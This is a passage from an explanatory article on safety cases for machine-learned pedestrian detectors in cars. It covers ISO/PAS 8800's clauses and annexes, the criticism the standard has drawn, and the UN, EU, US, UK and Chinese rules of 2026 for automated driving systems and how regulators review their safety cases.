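The data have their own lifecycle of seven activities: safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. The safety analysis is the most useful addition for this example, because the team has to consider how a fault in the data could lead to harm before it finds such a fault in a test. The team could then write a rule for labelling half-hidden people and check a sample of the labels against it. ISO devotes about 15 pages to data, more than twice as many as to the assurance argument.

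The engineers then test the model, integrate it into the AI system and test the system, using simulation and physical tests. A separate safety analysis draws on the test results. If the detector did poorly on partly hidden people, the team would look for the reason and not just count the misses in an average.

The clauses on operation cover field data, measures to keep the system safe in use, and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. They also cover retraining, and validating and approving the new model before the company puts it into cars. Another clause deals with confidence in the software frameworks that developers use for training, since a fault in one could affect every model trained with it.

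The ISO/PAS 8800 clause on assurance arguments describes their context, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the argument. Annex B gives an example structure in about 14 pages, and Annex C analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, the subject of the Waterloo studies of 2017 and 2018. Another annex explains how to identify software units within a system based on neural networks, which matters because many methods in ISO 26262 apply to units. Annex E works through an example of STPA, a hazard-analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson, one of the best-known critics of safety arguments. STPA is compatible with the safety arguments that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends, because an argument needs a list of hazards and STPA is one way to get it.

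Most of the premises in the Bosch argument have a counterpart in the document:

| Premise of the 2017 argument | Main treatment in ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|
| Measurable requirements for the detector (C1) | Clause 9, safety requirements |
| A type of network that can meet them (A3) | Clause 10, choice of AI technology and architecture |
| Training data that reflect the environment (G2) | Clause 11, data |
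| Robustness against distributional shift (G3) | Clauses 11 and 14, dataset maintenance and field data |
| Uniform behaviour in critical situations (G4) | Clauses 12 and 13, testing and safety analysis |
| Robustness against platform differences (G5) | Clauses 12 and 15, integration and development tools |
| Robustness against changes in the surrounding system (G6) | Clause 14, re-validation and re-approval |
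| An acceptable risk for the whole car | Outside the scope |

This match is weaker support for the 2017 list than it seems, because Burton worked on both documents. Still, other specialists and national standards bodies had a chance to object to the newer document. Rushby wanted safety cases to adapt templates that a whole community had examined, and ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest to such a template for learned components in cars.

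### Replacement or standard practice

ISO states in the document's introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on processes or products that would achieve an acceptably low risk. Its reasons are that AI's uses and their safety requirements vary too widely and that the technology is changing too fast. The document therefore focuses on principles that support a "project-specific assurance argument".

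For the most part, the new documents don't replace an argument from first principles, because the principal one for cars calls for each project to write its own. A team that does so is now following an ISO document, whereas in 2018 it would have been following a research proposal. Any team that relies on a checklist instead now has to justify that choice.

A team could still use ISO/PAS 8800 as a checklist, copying the structure in Annex B and attaching a report to each box without asking whether the causes of error in its own car are the ones in the example. One way to check is to delete every reference to the document from the safety case and see whether an argument is left. "We carried out a dataset safety analysis under Clause 11" would no longer support the case, but a test result such as "In 4,000 independent encounters with wheelchair users, the detector lost three of them for more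 than half a second" still would. That result puts the rate of such losses below about 0.2% with 95% confidence, which a reviewer can compare with the permitted rate without having read any standard.

The document does save companies from having to identify the relevant topics themselves. In 2018 each company had to work out on its own, for example, that datasets need maintenance or that training frameworks can contain faults. A company that now omits either topic has to explain why.

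### Objections to ISO/PAS 8800

The most common complaint about ISO/PAS 8800 is that it lacks numerical targets. A developer could permit a miss rate of one in a thousand or one in a million and still follow every clause. As the BMW framework pointed out, ISO/PAS 8800 also doesn't explain how to derive the rate from the risk of the whole car. No single threshold would suit every car, so it is reasonable not to set one. The lack of a method is harder to defend, since a standard could prescribe how each developer should derive the figure.

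Others will object that the document is too general. ISO says it concentrates on machine learning but does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks, which nearly all learned perception uses. Feakins and colleagues had similar trouble with the document's brief treatment of value alignment. But a committee that had written detailed rules for the detectors of 2020 would have had to start again when companies moved to end-to-end driving models.

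Developers can also reasonably complain about instability. ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publishing it. On 16 March, ISO recorded the proposal for Part 2 as abandoned, which ended an attempt to continue the document as a PAS in several parts. On 7 October, ISO registered two projects for full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements and a lifecycle for any AI technology, and later parts can add details for particular methods, such as machine learning. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) lists another project, a technical report that ISO began in June.

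The division into parts addresses the complaint about generality, at least in principle, because ISO could revise the part on machine learning without changing the others. It doesn't help a company that is designing a car now. Full standards usually take two or three years from registration, so the company may have to start with ISO/PAS 8800 and finish under its successor. Evidence about the detector itself would keep much more of its value after that change than evidence that the team had followed particular clauses.

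### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulators have also moved towards safety cases. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved identical rules in two votes because two treaties with different members govern such rules. In one vote, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted unanimously for the rules. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, added them to a 1998 agreement.

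According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the rules require a manufacturer to submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley Austin called it the "center of gravity" of the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, credible test methods, a recorder for safety-related data, and a process for monitoring the cars in use and reporting serious events.

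The requirements for driving itself are qualitative. For example, the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must detect and respond to objects that matter for the driving task. The car must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). None of these requirements sets a permitted rate of missed pedestrians. When the draft went to the forum in March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that it relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

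Even what a car has to perceive is unsettled. At a meeting in May, an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the question. Regulators now have trouble defining road users in general, much as Salay and Czarnecki had trouble specifying a pedestrian.

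The two versions of the rules have different legal effects. The version under the 1958 agreement is to become UN Regulation No. 185, which was not yet in force in early December 2026. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, although UN News had expected the process to take about a month. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. A country can accept the regulation but delay applying it.

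The June vote established Global Technical Regulation No. 26, the version of the rules under the 1998 agreement. It does not bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law, and countries that use it can set stricter rules.

### National and European law

American federal law does not require a safety case for automated vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which must by law be specific and objective, and a rule about "unreasonable risk" fits that system badly. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA described the draft's safety-case requirement and asked how the draft might relate to future American rules. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the draft into its own regulations, though it might influence what American regulators consider credible evidence.

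*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer has to convince an approval authority that the system poses no unreasonable risk, which in substance requires a safety case. Unlike the UN rules, the original text also includes a number. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit, though manufacturers may use other measures. BMW's illustrative figures put human driving in traffic jams at 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. A system that drives only in traffic jams could therefore meet the European limit and still cause ten times as many deaths per hour as human drivers, so the footnote rightly limits the comparison to similar services and situations.

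Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but still has to write much of the detailed legislation under it, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. China, which led the drafting of the core of the UN rules, is preparing mandatory national standards for cars at Levels 3 and 4. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that these will build on the UN rules and add more detailed technical requirements. The announcement did not mention whether those requirements would include a safety case.

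### Who reads the safety case

The value of a legal duty to submit a safety case depends on how well the case is reviewed. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks. If a manufacturer's safety case leaves out half-hidden pedestrians and the first authority doesn't notice, no other authority has to review the case. This makes Leveson's doubts about regulators' expertise more serious, because the least thorough authority could decide for dozens of countries.

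The UN working party is writing guidance to reduce such differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspectors interpret the rules the same way and agree on evidence. In October NHTSA sent the drafting group a list of possible chapters, including one on the safety case (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

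GlobalAutoRegs reports a plan for at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the June vote, but in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called the regulations "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" and not a definitive validation of the technology. Until the guidance is more specific, an authority that receives a safety case for a learned detector will have to judge for itself whether a permitted miss rate is low enough and whether the test data support it.
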